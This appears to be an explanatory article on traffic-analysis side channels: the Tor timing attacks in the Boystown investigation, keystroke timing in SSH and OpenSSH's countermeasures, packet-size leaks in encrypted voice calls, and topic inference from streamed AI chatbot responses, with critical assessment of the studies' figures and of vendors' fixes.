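An active observer can create a distinctive traffic pattern instead of waiting for one. *On the Effectiveness of NetFlow-Based Deanonymization of Tor Onion Services* (2026) tests an attack that induces a download and looks for the same pattern in NetFlow records, the traffic summaries that network equipment produces. With 12,041 candidates, nearly all from real Tor traffic, the attack picked the right one every time. But the highest correlation for a wrong candidate was 0.68 and the lowest for a correct one was only 0.72, so a much larger pool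 might well contain a wrong candidate that scores higher than the correct one.

### The Boystown investigation

German police apparently used timing in this way against an administrator of Boystown, a platform for child sexual abuse material with more than 400,000 accounts. Moßbrucker and Bongen (2024) revealed this in *Investigations in the so-called darknet*, for the television programmes Panorama and STRG_F. They had seen documents showing four successful measures in one investigation, and described them as the first documented cases worldwide. According to heise online's *Boystown investigations*, a cruder form of the method reportedly played a role earlier, in 2017, when a German forum went offline every day at the moment its operator's home internet connection reset.

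The Boystown administrator used Ricochet, a messenger in which each user's computer acts as an onion service, so messages never pass through an exit relay. Investigators chatting with a suspect on Ricochet know one end of the connection because they choose when to send each message. In heise online's account, which is partly conjecture, they monitored several hundred relays for packets that matched their messages in timing and approximate size. Eventually the suspect's software would choose one of these relays as the one next to the guard, and that relay could see the guard's address.

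Police needed a year and a half to identify the guard, according to one participant's notes on the German documentaries in *Update on an upcoming German broadcasting story about Tor/Onion Services* (tor-relays mailing list, 2024). Moßbrucker and Bongen report that the authorities have monitored individual relays for months and sometimes years, and that the number of relays under surveillance in Germany has reportedly risen sharply.

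Two of the four measures involved Ricochet. The other two involved ordinary onion services, according to a list of public findings on Matthias Marx's website, marx.wtf. Marx is a spokesperson for the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, and reviewed some of the documents. The prosecutors would neither confirm nor deny the timing analysis, and the federal police declined to comment. The public evidence is therefore the reporters' account and the judgement of the experts who saw the documents. Marx told the reporters that the documents strongly suggest repeated and successful timing attacks over several years.

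### Help from a phone company

The police could not identify the suspect from the guard's address alone, but a foreign authority had told them that the administrator went online through Telefónica's German mobile network. heise online's *"Boystown" forum* reports that on 17 December 2020 a Frankfurt court ordered the company to record, for up to three months, which customers connected to a server named by the police. Telefónica had almost 43 million mobile customers at the time, but the search succeeded within days.

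The company reportedly deleted innocent customers' data at once and did not give it to the police. marx.wtf questions how it could do this without already knowing who the suspect was. The suspect's online habits probably helped, because anyone with a Ricochet user's address can tell when that user is online, and the police could compare those times with customers' connections to the guard.

In 2022 a court sentenced the administrator to more than ten years in prison. According to heise online, timing analysis only shortened the list of suspects, and the proof had to come from conventional police work.

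Legal experts doubted that German law allowed this kind of search, known as IP catching. *New surveillance method revealed* (2025) still described Boystown as the only documented case. The authorities and network operators have not disclosed how often they use it, according to heise online's *Government, investigators and providers want to keep IP catching secret*.

In November 2025, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court suspended a related order for up to six months (BVerfG, *1 BvR 2317/25*, 2025). A provider had objected to searching the address lookups of about 40 million customers for requests to one server. The court left open whether such orders are lawful. It saw no sign that the offences in that case were especially serious, so it might be more willing to allow such an order in an investigation like Boystown.

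### The Tor Project's reply

The Tor Project replied on the day of the report in *Is Tor still safe to use?* (isabela and pavel, 2024). It believed that police had identified one user of an old version of Ricochet, which its developers had long since retired, but it could not check this because the reporters had not given it the documents. The user's software lacked Vanguards, which limits which relays can be next to the guard so that an attacker's relay seldom ends up there.

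The point about outdated software is only partly reassuring, because Ricochet-Refresh, the maintained successor, gained this protection only in June 2022, more than a year after Boystown shut down. Users who had switched to it during the attacks, which the Tor Project dates to between 2019 and 2021, would still have lacked the protection. In an October update, isabela and pavel said they could not confirm whether the ordinary onion service in the case had Vanguards, though it probably did not.

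The Tor Project says it has since flagged thousands of suspicious relays for removal and introduced checks for large groups of relays run by a single operator. Onion services are still not immune to timing attacks. Constantinides and Vassiliou (2026), in *A traffic analysis attack against Introduction Protocol and Onion Services*, tested such an attack on the live network against their own onion service. By contacting the service repeatedly, they could identify one relay after another along the path to it, while observing only one relay at each stage. The attack's speed depended on how often Tor selected the relays and how much other traffic they carried.

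### One suspect or every user

The Boystown case is good evidence that a state can trace one Tor user if it has enough time, many relays under observation and help from the user's internet provider. The tracing also depended on the target staying online for long periods and answering messages. Someone who opens a few pages in Tor Browser gives an observer much less traffic to analyze, as isabela and pavel point out. Moßbrucker told the German broadcaster DW that presumably only government agencies can monitor enough of the network. But a quiet onion service may be easier to monitor than a busy one. According to marx.wtf, Moßbrucker's example was a whistleblowing platform, which has little traffic until a source submits something.

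Nothing published about the case shows that the police used machine learning, and they may not have needed it. They produced the traffic pattern themselves and could repeat it until few chance matches remained, as with Telegram channels. DeepCorr and its successors are designed for a harder problem, in which the observer doesn't cause the traffic and can't prompt more of it.

The reports don't include a false-positive rate, how often the method failed, or how many other suspects the police tried it on. We therefore can't tell from this case whether automated correlation of thousands of users would work. An agency attempting that wouldn't have someone chatting with each user or a tip about each user's provider, and it would face base rates like those in *InstantCoFFEA*.

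## SSH and voice calls: recovering typing and speech from packets

The methods described so far reveal whom people contact or what they read. In some systems, packets can also reveal part of the content, because their timing or size varies with a person's keystrokes or speech.

SSH (Secure Shell) lets an administrator type commands on one computer and run them on another over an encrypted connection. It replaced programs such as telnet, which sent everything, including passwords, unencrypted.

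The letters an SSH user types normally appear on screen only after the remote computer sends them back. So that letters appear as the user types, the user's program sends each keystroke almost immediately, in its own packet. The gaps between packets therefore closely match the gaps between keystrokes.

SSH sends the whole login password in one packet, so it is not exposed in this way. But administrators often type more passwords after connecting, for example to gain full control of the machine or to log in from there to a third one, and those passwords travel one character at a time. The server did not echo them, since a password should not appear on the screen, so in 2001 an observer could look for a run of keystrokes without echoes and count the characters.

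### From rhythm to likely letters

Song, Wagner and Tian (2001), in *Timing Analysis of Keystrokes and Timing Attacks on SSH*, studied how much the time between keystrokes reveals about which keys were pressed. For their main measurements, a touch typist typed 142 pairs of keys, 30 to 40 times each. Pairs typed with alternate hands took less than 150 milliseconds. Pairs typed with the same finger took longer, and a letter and a digit typed with the same hand took longest.

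Most pairs took between 50 and 250 milliseconds on average, and repetitions of the same pair varied by about 30 milliseconds (one standard deviation). Many pairs therefore overlap, and a single interval seldom identifies the keys. It can still make some pairs more likely than others. Song and colleagues described the timing of each pair *q* with a bell curve. If all pairs are equally likely beforehand, the probability of *q* after an interval *y* is

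Pr(q | y) = Pr(y | q) / Σ Pr(y | q′),

where the sum runs over all 142 pairs. On average, an interval provided 1.2 bits of information. Choosing among 142 equally likely pairs involves log₂ 142 ≈ 7.15 bits of uncertainty, so about 5.95 bits remain, as much as with 62 equally likely pairs.

The researchers inferred whole passwords from key pairs using a hidden Markov model, a statistical model of a sequence of unobserved states. Here, the states are the key pairs, and the observer sees only the intervals they produce. Neighbouring pairs share a key, so a pair ending in "b" must be followed by one beginning with "b", which rules out many combinations. An algorithm then lists possible passwords from most to least likely.

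In ten tests, a typist practised a random eight-character password and then typed it over SSH. The median position of the correct password was about 1% of the way down the list of candidates ranked by keystroke timing. Without timing information, a guesser would on average have to try half of all possible passwords, so the researchers reported a 50-fold speed-up. The mean position was 2.7%, which corresponds to a speed-up of about 19-fold. In the researchers' example, a PC of the time would need 65 days to find a password of eight random lower-case letters and digits, and a 50-fold speed-up would cut this to 1.3 days.

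### Testing the objections

SSH Communications Security, which sold SSH software, denied that the attack was a practical threat. A few months later, four students at the University of Virginia examined the dispute in *Analysis of the Feasibility of Keystroke Timing Attacks Over SSH Connections* (Hogye, Hughes and colleagues, 2001), which quotes the company's arguments.

The company argued that an attacker would need samples of the victim's own typing, and therefore the victim's cooperation. Song and colleagues had already tested this by using two people's typing data to guess passwords typed by four people. The correct password had a median position of 4.8% in the 28 cases where the data came from someone else, compared with about 2.9% in the ten cases where it came from the same person. The 4.8% median is still a roughly tenfold speed-up, but the results ranged from 0.1% to 62.3%, which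 is worse than guessing without timing information.

The company also said a realistic attack would need about 120 terabytes of memory. This objection was weak even then, because Song and colleagues had reduced their method's memory use by splitting long passwords into segments of three or four intervals.

Its doubts about locating the password were better founded. Hogye and colleagues could easily spot a password on a server running an older version of the company's software. They found no clear pattern on two servers with newer software, one of them using OpenSSH, because these servers sent dummy packets in place of the missing echoes.

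The students' own main objection was network delay. Song and colleagues had relied on measurements from 1993 suggesting that delays often varied by less than 10 milliseconds. The students measured a variation of about 48 milliseconds and concluded that it would hide the typing rhythm. If each interval picks up an independent error of that size, the spread for a typical key pair grows from 30 milliseconds to

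√(30² + 48²) ≈ 57 milliseconds.

This would blur the small differences between pairs but leave some of the larger ones visible. The observer's location also matters, because someone who runs the user's Wi-Fi records the packets before most of the delay occurs. The students acknowledged this but thought such a position much less useful to an attacker.

The CERT Coordination Center, a US organisation that coordinates the reporting of security flaws, also noted in *Weaknesses in the SSH protocol simplify brute-force attacks against passwords* (2001) that the method needs accurate timing. It added that researchers had demonstrated the method only on short sequences from touch typists with regular habits, and that it makes passwords easier to guess but doesn't reveal a usable one.

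The most serious limitation is that the attacker still has to guess the password. The speed-up helps someone who can test guesses quickly, for example against a stolen file of scrambled passwords, but guessing at a login prompt is slow and conspicuous. The company estimated that the attack weakens a password by about as much as removing one character. This is right for passwords made of random lower-case letters and digits, and adding two characters would more than make up for the loss, even though the timing of those keystrokes also leaks information.

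The CERT Coordination Center also warned that a stronger login method does not help, because the leak comes from what people type after logging in.

### Language models and whole sentences

Random passwords are unusually hard to recover, since one character doesn't help predict the next. English is far more predictable. Song and colleagues cite an estimate of 0.6 to 1.3 bits per letter, which is about as much as a single interval between keystrokes revealed in their tests. They expected that timing could help recover text or commands, given a good enough model of the language, but left this to others.

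Qiu, Chuang and colleagues supplied that model in *KeyTAR* (2026). They trained language models to translate lists of intervals into English, using a public collection of 136 million keystrokes from 168,960 volunteers who had each copied 15 sentences. They counted a reconstruction as successful if it needed fewer than one single-character correction for every ten characters in the sentence. The table shows the results with exact keyboard timings.

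| Method | First guess successful | Success within five guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden Markov model | 0% | 0% |
| KREEP, an earlier program for recognising search queries | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| T5, a language model | 16.8% | 33.5% |
| OLMo 1B, a language model | 21.1% | 34.9% |

The hidden Markov model's failure is consistent with the 2001 result, because a password guesser can try billions of candidates, while the model had at most five attempts at a whole sentence.

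OLMo tended to get a sentence almost exactly right or badly wrong. Qiu and colleagues point out that an attacker can often tell whether it succeeded, because its leading guesses are similar in meaning when it succeeds and differ widely when it fails. This makes a 21% success rate more useful to an attacker than it sounds. But a successful reconstruction can still contain an important error, as when "this week" became "next week" in one of them.

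The experiment did not use SSH traffic. For a more realistic test, the researchers recovered the timings by monitoring a computer's processor cache, its small store of fast memory, while software replayed the volunteers' typing. The success rate in this test was 17%. The volunteers had copied their sentences, so the timings contain few of the pauses people make when deciding what to write. Many volunteers also typed the same sentences, so a model could succeed by recognising a sentence from its training data. The researchers divided their test data by whether the sentence and the typist had appeared in training, and the results for new sentences are the relevant ones for private writing.

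SSH users mostly type short commands, file names and passwords. A language model trained on English would help recover an e-mail written over SSH, but would hardly help at all with a random password. The 2026 study therefore shows that typing rhythm is a greater threat to prose than it seemed in 2001, but not that SSH passwords have become easier to recover.

Typing rhythm can also show who is typing. Niedermayer, Monschein and Waldhorst (2025), in *Client–Agnostic Continuous Authentication via Keystroke–Induced Traffic Patterns*, use keystroke traffic to check a user's identity throughout a session. *User Authentication on Remote Connections with Siamese Networks* (2025) tests neural networks for the same purpose on keystrokes sent over encrypted connections with added network delay. Both methods are meant for security and could expose an intruder using a stolen password. But a network observer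 might use the same signal to recognise someone who wants to stay anonymous, a risk that Song and colleagues mentioned in 2001.

### Twenty-two years to a fuller defence

The missing echoes were easy to fix. In 2001, security researchers Dug Song and Solar Designer devised a defence for OpenSSH, a free and widely used version of SSH. When someone types a password, the server sends back dummy packets that look like echoes. OpenSSH's developers have since dated the defence to version 2.9.9, but Solar Designer checked the code and found it already in the 2.5 series (*Re*, 2024).

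Dummy echoes make a password harder to find, but they don't hide the rhythm of the keystrokes. Random delays don't hide it reliably either. Song and colleagues calculated that even delays of up to half a second would largely average out if an observer recorded the same password 50 times. They recommended sending packets at a constant rate during typing, whether or not the user had pressed a key. At one packet every 50 milliseconds, this would use 1,280 bytes per second, which a modem could handle.

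OpenSSH did not adopt anything like this for 22 years. In August 2023, Chris Rapier of the Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center asked about the status of the problem on the developers' mailing list, in a thread titled *Packet Timing and Data Leaks*. Damien Miller, an OpenSSH developer, replied that the broader timing leak was "not yet fixed" (quoted in Rapier, 2023). Rapier disliked the idea of a constant stream of packets because of the extra code and traffic, but Miller favoured sending packets at fixed intervals, with fake keystrokes continuing for a while after the user stops typing (Miller, 2023).

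Version 9.5 introduced this defence two months later. According to the release notes from OpenSSH (2023), the user's program sends small amounts of typed data at fixed intervals, every 20 milliseconds by default, and keeps sending fake keystrokes for a random time after the last real one. This delays each keystroke by ten milliseconds on average, which few people would notice.

The fake keystrokes provide most of the protection. Waiting for the next slot changes the interval between two keystrokes by only about eight milliseconds (one standard deviation), which is small compared with the 30 milliseconds by which people's typing already varies. An observer who could pick out the real keystrokes would therefore still have nearly all the timing information that Song and colleagues used.

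### The flaw in the defence

For nine months, a logic error in OpenSSH versions 9.5 to 9.7 let an observer detect real keystrokes among the fake ones, because the program sent fake packets even when it had a real keystroke to send. Philippos Giavridis found the error, as did Jacky Wei En Kung, Daniel Hugenroth and Alastair Beresford at the University of Cambridge. OpenSSH (2024) fixed it, as CVE-2024-39894, in version 9.8, released on 1 July.

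The Cambridge researchers also found that the error had undone the defence from 2001. An observer could again tell when someone was typing a password, so users who had upgraded for better protection were worse off in this respect. OpenSSH describes the exposed timing information as "fairly limited" because it was accurate only to 20 milliseconds. That is not very reassuring, because a 20-millisecond clock hides little by itself.

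Red Hat's *CVE-2024-39894* rates the flaw's severity at 3.1 out of 10 and lists a score of 7.5 from cve.org, the public catalogue of flaws. The lower score is more plausible because the flaw reveals only the timing of keystrokes, while the higher one is based on a serious threat to the integrity and availability of data.

An active attacker could also switch off part of the defence by deleting a message at the start of a connection. OpenSSH fixed this in version 9.6.

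### Hundreds of packets for one keystroke

Users soon noticed the extra traffic. In the forum thread *Why does ssh session in FreeBSD 14.0 generate enormous amount of packets?*, one person counted 100 to 226 packets per key press. *Why does SSH send 100 packets per keystroke?* (Royalty, 2026) reports 270 packets in two seconds after a single keystroke.

Royalty was developing a game that people play over SSH and wanted it to support at least 2,000 players at once. With a few hundred automated players connected, removing the dummy traffic cut processor use from about 30% to 12% and bandwidth from 6.5 to 3 megabits per second. The extra load is trivial for one person typing. In Royalty's recording, the dummy traffic came to about six kilobytes, less than a small picture on a web page.

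Royalty stopped the dummy packets by changing the server, because the user's program sends them only to servers that advertise support for them. This is reasonable for a public game, but the same change lets any server operator turn off part of the users' protection without asking them.

The defence also delayed the start of graphical programs over SSH, a problem OpenSSH (2025) fixed. Before the defence's first release, procmem (2023), a developer of the privacy-focused operating system Whonix, warned in *Privacy improving suggestions for ObscureKeystrokeTiming* that the steady rhythm might identify a computer, because no two hardware clocks run at exactly the same speed.

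The server's output can also remain visible. In Royalty's recording, the server answered the keystroke with one packet of 564 bytes among many of 36 bytes. Song and colleagues had warned that the server would need to send at a constant rate too. The August 2026 release notes (OpenSSH, 2026) list no change to the keystroke defence. None of the keystroke studies described here tested the corrected version, so an observer's error rate against it has not been measured.

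### Speech in the size of packets

Voice calls leak information mainly through packet size. Calling software divides speech into short pieces, often 20 milliseconds long, and compresses each one with a program called a codec. A variable-rate codec uses more bits for sounds that are hard to reproduce, so a vowel usually needs more than a hissing "s" or "f". Encryption adds a fixed number of bytes to each packet, so the sizes of the encrypted packets still vary with the sounds.

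In 2007, Charles Wright and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University used these sizes to identify which of 21 languages people were speaking. They identified the language correctly 66% of the time, compared with about 5% for random guessing.

The following year, in *Spot Me if You Can*, Wright and colleagues searched encrypted speech for particular sentences. They used a pronunciation dictionary and recordings of other speakers to predict the packet sizes a sentence would produce, so they needed no recording of the target speaker. They then used a hidden Markov model to find matching stretches of the call, allowing for people who speak faster or drop a sound. On average, the method found about half of the occurrences, and about half of its detections were correct. For some sentences, accuracy was above 90%.

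These tests used sentences read aloud from a standard speech collection, and the test audio contained the sentences the program was searching for. Any particular sentence is so rare in ordinary calls that if the program searched everyone's calls for it, nearly every detection would be false. The program would be more useful against a known person whose words can be predicted.

In 2010, Benoît Dupasquier and colleagues showed that Skype calls leaked too, identifying sentences from a known set with about 60% accuracy, and 83% under favourable conditions.

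In 2011, Andrew White and colleagues at the University of North Carolina tried the harder task of transcribing encrypted calls without a list of sentences to look for. Their method in *Phonotactic Reconstruction of Encrypted VoIP Conversations* split the sequence of packet sizes where one speech sound seemed to end and another to begin. It then guessed each sound, grouped the sounds into words, and used the statistics of English to choose between possible words.

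One of the best transcripts rendered "Change involves the displacement of form" as "Codes involves the displacement of aim". The researchers scored transcripts with METEOR, a machine-translation metric on which 0.5 out of 1 roughly marks an understandable text. Only a small share of transcripts of unfamiliar sentences reached that score. The study showed that fragments of unknown speech can leak, but an eavesdropper could not have followed an ordinary conversation this way. Today's language models might be better at turning uncertain sounds into words, as they are with keystrokes, but the attack would still require packets whose sizes vary with the speech.

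### Constant-rate audio

A constant-rate codec removes that variation by using the same number of bits for every piece of speech. In 2012 the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many internet standards, published guidelines (RFC 6562) warning about variable-rate audio in encrypted calls, especially where the speech is predictable, as in recorded announcements.

Signal's public source code has for years set its codec, Opus, to a constant rate, so the studies of 2008 and 2011 do not show that an observer could recover speech from Signal calls. WhatsApp is less clear because its code is not public. Its technical paper on encryption describes how the two phones agree on a key for a call but does not specify whether the audio packets have a constant size. End-to-end encryption alone would not prevent the leak, which comes from how an app compresses the audio before encrypting it.

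Even with constant-rate audio, an observer can see when a call starts and ends, which can help link the two people on it. If the app sends fewer packets during silence, the observer can also see when each person is speaking.

### Removing the signal or masking it

Constant-rate audio makes all packets the same size, which leaves a classifier nothing to learn from. Where it is possible, removing the signal this way is more robust than masking it with fake keystrokes, as OpenSSH does. Masking works only as long as nobody can distinguish the real packets from the fake ones. A logic error in OpenSSH made that possible for three releases, and users had no reason to notice because typing still worked normally.

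A call already sends packets continuously, so making them all the same size requires only some extra data or a slight loss of sound quality. But an SSH connection is silent when nobody is typing, so hiding when someone types requires sending traffic that would not otherwise exist.

SSH already removes the signal for the login password by sending it all at once. It could do the same for all other input by sending each line only when the user presses Enter. But many programs that people run over SSH, such as text editors, have to react to every key, so of the two repairs, only masking is available for them.

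## AI chatbots: inferring the topic of an encrypted conversation

AI chatbots normally have only transport encryption, so the provider can read every conversation. Microsoft nevertheless describes such chats as "end-to-end encrypted", which is true only if the provider counts as one of the two ends. Researchers have tested how much a network observer can learn. If the hospital employee uses a work computer to ask a chatbot how the law protects whistleblowers, the employer would need to learn only the topic, not the exact words.

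### Why the answer arrives in pieces

Language models produce text one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word, averaging about four and a half characters in English. A long answer takes a while to produce, so most chatbots send each token or small group of tokens as soon as it is ready. This is called streaming, and it is why the text appears bit by bit.

Suppose the answer begins "You may be protected" and each word is one token. If each space is counted with the word after it, the four pieces are 3, 4, 3 and 10 characters long. The server wraps each piece in the same technical information, say 100 bytes, and TLS adds another 22. The observer sees pieces of 125, 126, 125 and 132 bytes, and can subtract 122 from each to recover the lengths. A streamed answer can reveal hundreds of these small lengths and the time between them, while an answer sent all at once would reveal only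 its total length.

In 2024, Roy Weiss, Daniel Ayzenshteyn and Yisroel Mirsky used these lengths to reconstruct the text of chatbots' answers. Many sentences fit the same series of lengths, so they trained a language model to find the most plausible one. The security company Cloudflare, which also hosts AI models, responded by adding a random amount of text to each piece.

Nicholas Carlini and Milad Nasr studied timing in the same year. Many services speed up their models by guessing several tokens ahead and checking the guesses together. Predictable text therefore arrives in quicker bursts than surprising text, so the timing depends on the content. According to the study's abstract, reprinted in Schneier's *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs* in February 2026, Carlini and Nasr could identify a conversation's broad topic, such as medical advice or coding help, with over 90% precision on open-source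 systems. On ChatGPT and Claude, they could distinguish between particular messages or tell which language the user was writing in.

### Twenty-eight models and one question

In *Whisper Leak* (2025), Geoff McDonald and Jonathan Bar Or, both at Microsoft at the time, studied whether an observer could pick out conversations on one sensitive topic even when a service hides the lengths of individual tokens by sending several together. They tested 28 models from most of the large providers.

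The sensitive topic was whether money laundering is legal. The researchers had a language model write 100 versions of this question, from "Is it illegal to clean dirty money?" to questions about legal precedents. They sent each version to each of the 28 models 100 times. They also sent 11,716 unrelated Quora questions, such as how plant cells divide, once each for comparison. They inserted extra spaces at random so that no two queries were identical. Otherwise, a provider might have reused a stored answer, and the classifier might have learned to recognise the faster reply instead of the topic.

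The researchers trained the classifiers on 80 of the versions and tested them on the other 20. They tried three kinds of classifier: one built from many small decision trees, a neural network that processes a sequence step by step, and a language model adapted to process packet sizes and times as if they were words. They tested each kind with sizes only, times only and both.

The researchers measured success by the area under the precision-recall curve, which, like the measure Cherubin and colleagues used at a Tor exit relay, averages precision over all levels of recall. A perfect classifier would score 100%. Guessing would score about 50% here, because nearly half of the test conversations were on topic. (SecurityWeek's *‘Whisper Leak’ LLM Side-Channel Attack Infers User Prompt Topics* wrongly calls the scores accuracy.)

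McDonald and Bar Or write that 17 of the 28 models had scores above 98%, but their detailed results list only 13 at 98.0% or higher and 17 above 97%. This discrepancy hardly affects the overall finding. The table shows some of the best scores any classifier achieved.

| Model | Provider | Tokens sent at a time | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | Mistral | 1 | 100.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek | 1 | 99.4% |
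| Qwen2.5 Plus | Alibaba | 4.4 | 99.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | OpenAI | 1 | 98.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | Microsoft | 1 | 93.4% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Anthropic | 6.0 | 91.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 17.7 | 84.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Google | 55.3 | 83.5% |
| Nova Pro | Amazon | 1 | 77.5% |

The attack scored between 82% and 84% against Google's three models and between 71% and 78% against Amazon's two. Google sends text in large pieces, which probably helps. But Alibaba also groups tokens and leaked almost as much as Mistral, while Amazon's Nova Pro leaked little even though it sent tokens one by one. The researchers don't explain these differences. The attack scored about five points lower against GPT-4o mini on Microsoft's servers than on OpenAI's, so the leak depends on how a company delivers the text as well as on the model.

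Packet sizes usually revealed more than timing. For Mistral Large, sizes alone gave a perfect score, while timing alone gave only 64%. For Google's models, however, timing was at least as useful as size.

The classifier relied on more than the length of the answers. In the Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast's *Whisper Leak* (2025), an interview with both researchers, McDonald recalled that it could recognise the topic before the answer had finished. Bar Or had also asked about money and about laundering machines, and the classifier did not mistake either for the target topic. The paper does not include these informal trials.

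### What 100% precision means here

Most chatbot conversations are not about money laundering, so McDonald and Bar Or also estimated how the classifiers would do if only one conversation in about 10,000 were on that topic. For 17 models, they projected 100% precision at 5% to 20% recall. Microsoft says this means an observer would catch some of the conversations it was looking for with "no false alarms", and that an internet provider or government agency could reliably identify people who ask about particular topics.

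The researchers had no recording of 10,000 innocent conversations for each sought one. They measured the false-positive rate on their test set and calculated what the precision would be if innocent conversations were far more common. The projection is therefore only as good as that rate, which depends on how many innocent conversations were in the test set. The paper doesn't give the number, but its results imply one. For four models, precision was 100% at 20% recall and 10.5% at 50% recall. A drop to exactly this figure is what one false alarm among about 2,343 innocent conversations would cause. One in 2,343 is 4.27 in 10,000, so

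0.5 / (0.5 + 4.27) ≈ 10.5%.

A fifth of 11,716 is also 2,343, so the researchers evidently held back a fifth of the unrelated questions for testing.

No false alarms among 2,343 conversations is a good result, but it can't show that the rate is zero. If the true rate were 1 in 780, a test of this size would still produce no false alarms about 5% of the time. At that rate, 10,000 innocent conversations would cause about 12.8 false alarms. With a recall of 20%, the precision would be

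0.2 / (0.2 + 12.8) ≈ 1.5%.

The true precision behind the projected 100% could therefore be anywhere from about 1.5% upwards. The researchers repeated each test five times with different random splits, but this does little to narrow the range. Even if a classifier had raised no false alarms on all 11,716 unrelated questions, the result would show only that its precision was at least about 7%. To support a claim of 90% precision at this recall and base rate, a test would need about 1.35 million unrelated conversations and no false alarms.

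McDonald and Bar Or acknowledge that they are extrapolating and recommend a conservative reading. They reported the best-performing classifier for each model, which makes the results look somewhat better than they should, since an observer would have to choose a classifier in advance.

The same data support the warning about targeted surveillance much better than the one about searching everybody's chats. If one in ten of a suspect's conversations is on the topic, a classifier with 20% recall would have a precision of about 95%, even with a false-positive rate of 1 in 780.

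### A topic or a single question

The researchers tested only one narrow topic. In the podcast, McDonald described the 100 versions as ways of asking the same question. Many of them invite nearly the same answer, which probably begins by confirming that money laundering is illegal. The classifier may have learned to recognise that answer, much as a website classifier recognises a page. A novelist asking how a character might launder money, or an accountant asking about a suspicious client, would get quite different replies, and nobody tested whether the classifier would detect them.

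The innocent questions were also easy to tell apart from the ones the observer was looking for. They ranged from rainbows to coding courses, so probably few were about tax evasion, fraud or banking law. Conversations on those subjects are the most likely to cause false alarms, and a real observer would come across them regularly.

Each prompt was a single question in a new conversation. Real users ask follow-up questions, paste in documents and change the subject. The researchers expect longer conversations to leak more because they contain more text. That is plausible for a conversation that stays on one topic, but one that covers several might be harder to classify. Bar Or pointed out that an observer might also need a separate classifier for each model because services stream so differently.

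More training data would help the observer. For GPT-4o on Microsoft's servers, the researchers collected 121,111 conversations, and all three classifiers were still improving as the training set grew.

### Three partial remedies

McDonald and Bar Or tested three ways to reduce the leak. Padding adds a random amount of text to each piece, batching sends several tokens together, and injection adds dummy packets of realistic size at random times. The table shows the effect on GPT-4o mini, which the researchers chose because it was highly exposed and hard to protect.

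| Remedy | Score before | Score after | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padding | 97.5% | 92.9% | A little extra data |
| Batching, five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text appears in larger steps |
| Injection | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |

The padding results come from new recordings of Microsoft's service with the protection switched on and off. The researchers only simulated batching and injection, by altering existing recordings. Batching worked much better for most of the other models, and the researchers estimate that groups of five or more tokens would remove most of the risk. The high score for Alibaba's model, which already sent more than four tokens at a time, is a reason to treat that estimate with caution. Injection lowered the score based on packet sizes from 90% to 72% for one of xAI's models but did nothing for Gemini 1.5 Flash.

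In the podcast, McDonald recommended combining padding with batches of about ten tokens. Models now write so quickly that users would hardly notice the difference. Bar Or preferred not to stream where nobody is waiting for the text, for example when a program labels photographs. Turning off streaming removes the sequence of lengths, but an observer still sees the total length of the answer and how long it took. Another 2024 study, by Tianchen Zhang, Gururaj Saileshwar and David Lie, found that this information can be enough to reveal the target language of a translation.

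The scores after treatment still look high, but Microsoft says that it verified its own padding and considers the remaining risk no longer practical. High scores are compatible with that view if the concern is mass surveillance. In the main test, GPT-4o mini on Microsoft's servers had a similar score, 93.4%, without any padding, but its projected precision for a topic that comes up once in 10,000 conversations was only 2.3% at a recall of 10%. An observer looking for rare conversations could do little with such low precision. Someone watching a single suspect might still find the attack useful, so "no longer a practical risk" is too strong as a general statement.

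### Who fixed it

The researchers began notifying providers in June 2025 and waited until November to publish. OpenAI and xAI introduced protections in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. OpenAI and Microsoft add random text of varying length to each piece of a response, and Mistral's fix has a similar effect. All the scores for the 28 models predate these changes.

Other providers declined to make changes, and several never replied despite repeated reminders. McDonald and Bar Or don't name them. Their tests also covered models hosted by Alibaba, Amazon, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Groq and Lambda, but a company's absence from the list of fixes doesn't show that it ignored the warning, because some were already batching tokens, probably for reasons unrelated to security.

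*NetEcho* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) is the nearest thing to an outside check of such protections. It examined seven common ways of delivering a model's answers and judged only one to be well protected, the official web chatbots of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. An observer of these sees only large padded packets of several thousand bytes. *NetEcho* based this judgement on inspection alone and did not try to defeat the protection.

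They did test the other six. They used medical and legal questions and tried to identify which of ten topics a conversation was about, so random guessing would be right 10% of the time.

| Service | Medical topics | Legal topics |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's web chatbot | 98% | 93% |
| DeepSeek's programming interface | 94% | 89% |
| GPT-4o's programming interface | 73% | 81% |
| A chatbot app built on GPT-4o | 92% | 89% |
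| Two self-hosted systems running Qwen3 | 87–92% | 86–90% |

The results for GPT-4o show a problem that the model's provider can't solve alone. Other companies build the model into their products through OpenAI's programming interface, or API. The API sent about two tokens at a time, which hid some of the detail, but the app's server decrypted these pairs and passed the text on one token at a time, exposing the detail again on users' connections. The server would also remove any padding the provider added. Many specialised medical and legal chatbots are built this way, and their users can't easily tell how the text reaches them.

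How well padding works may also depend on the service. In a simulation by Zhang, Wu and colleagues, padding left the observer with only the number of tokens that arrived together. This number was no use against GPT-4o, where accuracy fell to 10% or 11%. For DeepSeek, which predicts several tokens at once, accuracy was still between 54% and 73%. McDonald and Bar Or had found the reverse, that the timing of OpenAI's models revealed more than that of DeepSeek's. The two studies measured timing differently and set different tasks, so it remains unclear which services need more than padding.

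*NetEcho* also claims to recover whole conversations with a success rate of 95%, but it counted a recovery as successful if it was on average at least 50% similar to the original. The recovered medical prompts scored between 0.94 and 0.96 out of 1 for similarity in meaning, but the closest examples in the researchers' own collection already scored 0.94 because the medical prompts all followed the same template. The legal results are better evidence of a leak. For the app built on GPT-4o, the recovered answers had a character-by-character similarity to the originals of 0.86, compared with 0.42 for the closest examples. But the observer knew which app the target was using, could query it freely, and had collected thousands of conversations on the same ten topics.

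### Whether the fixes have held

None of these studies shows whether the protections introduced in 2025 work against an observer who has adapted to them. *NetEcho* can't settle the question for OpenAI's programming interface. It describes the interface as unpadded, but McDonald and Bar Or cite padding that OpenAI added in August 2025, so its tests may predate the change. Some of its data also came from the plain text of the answers instead of from recorded packets. Microsoft's test of its own fix is therefore the only published measurement of a deployed protection.

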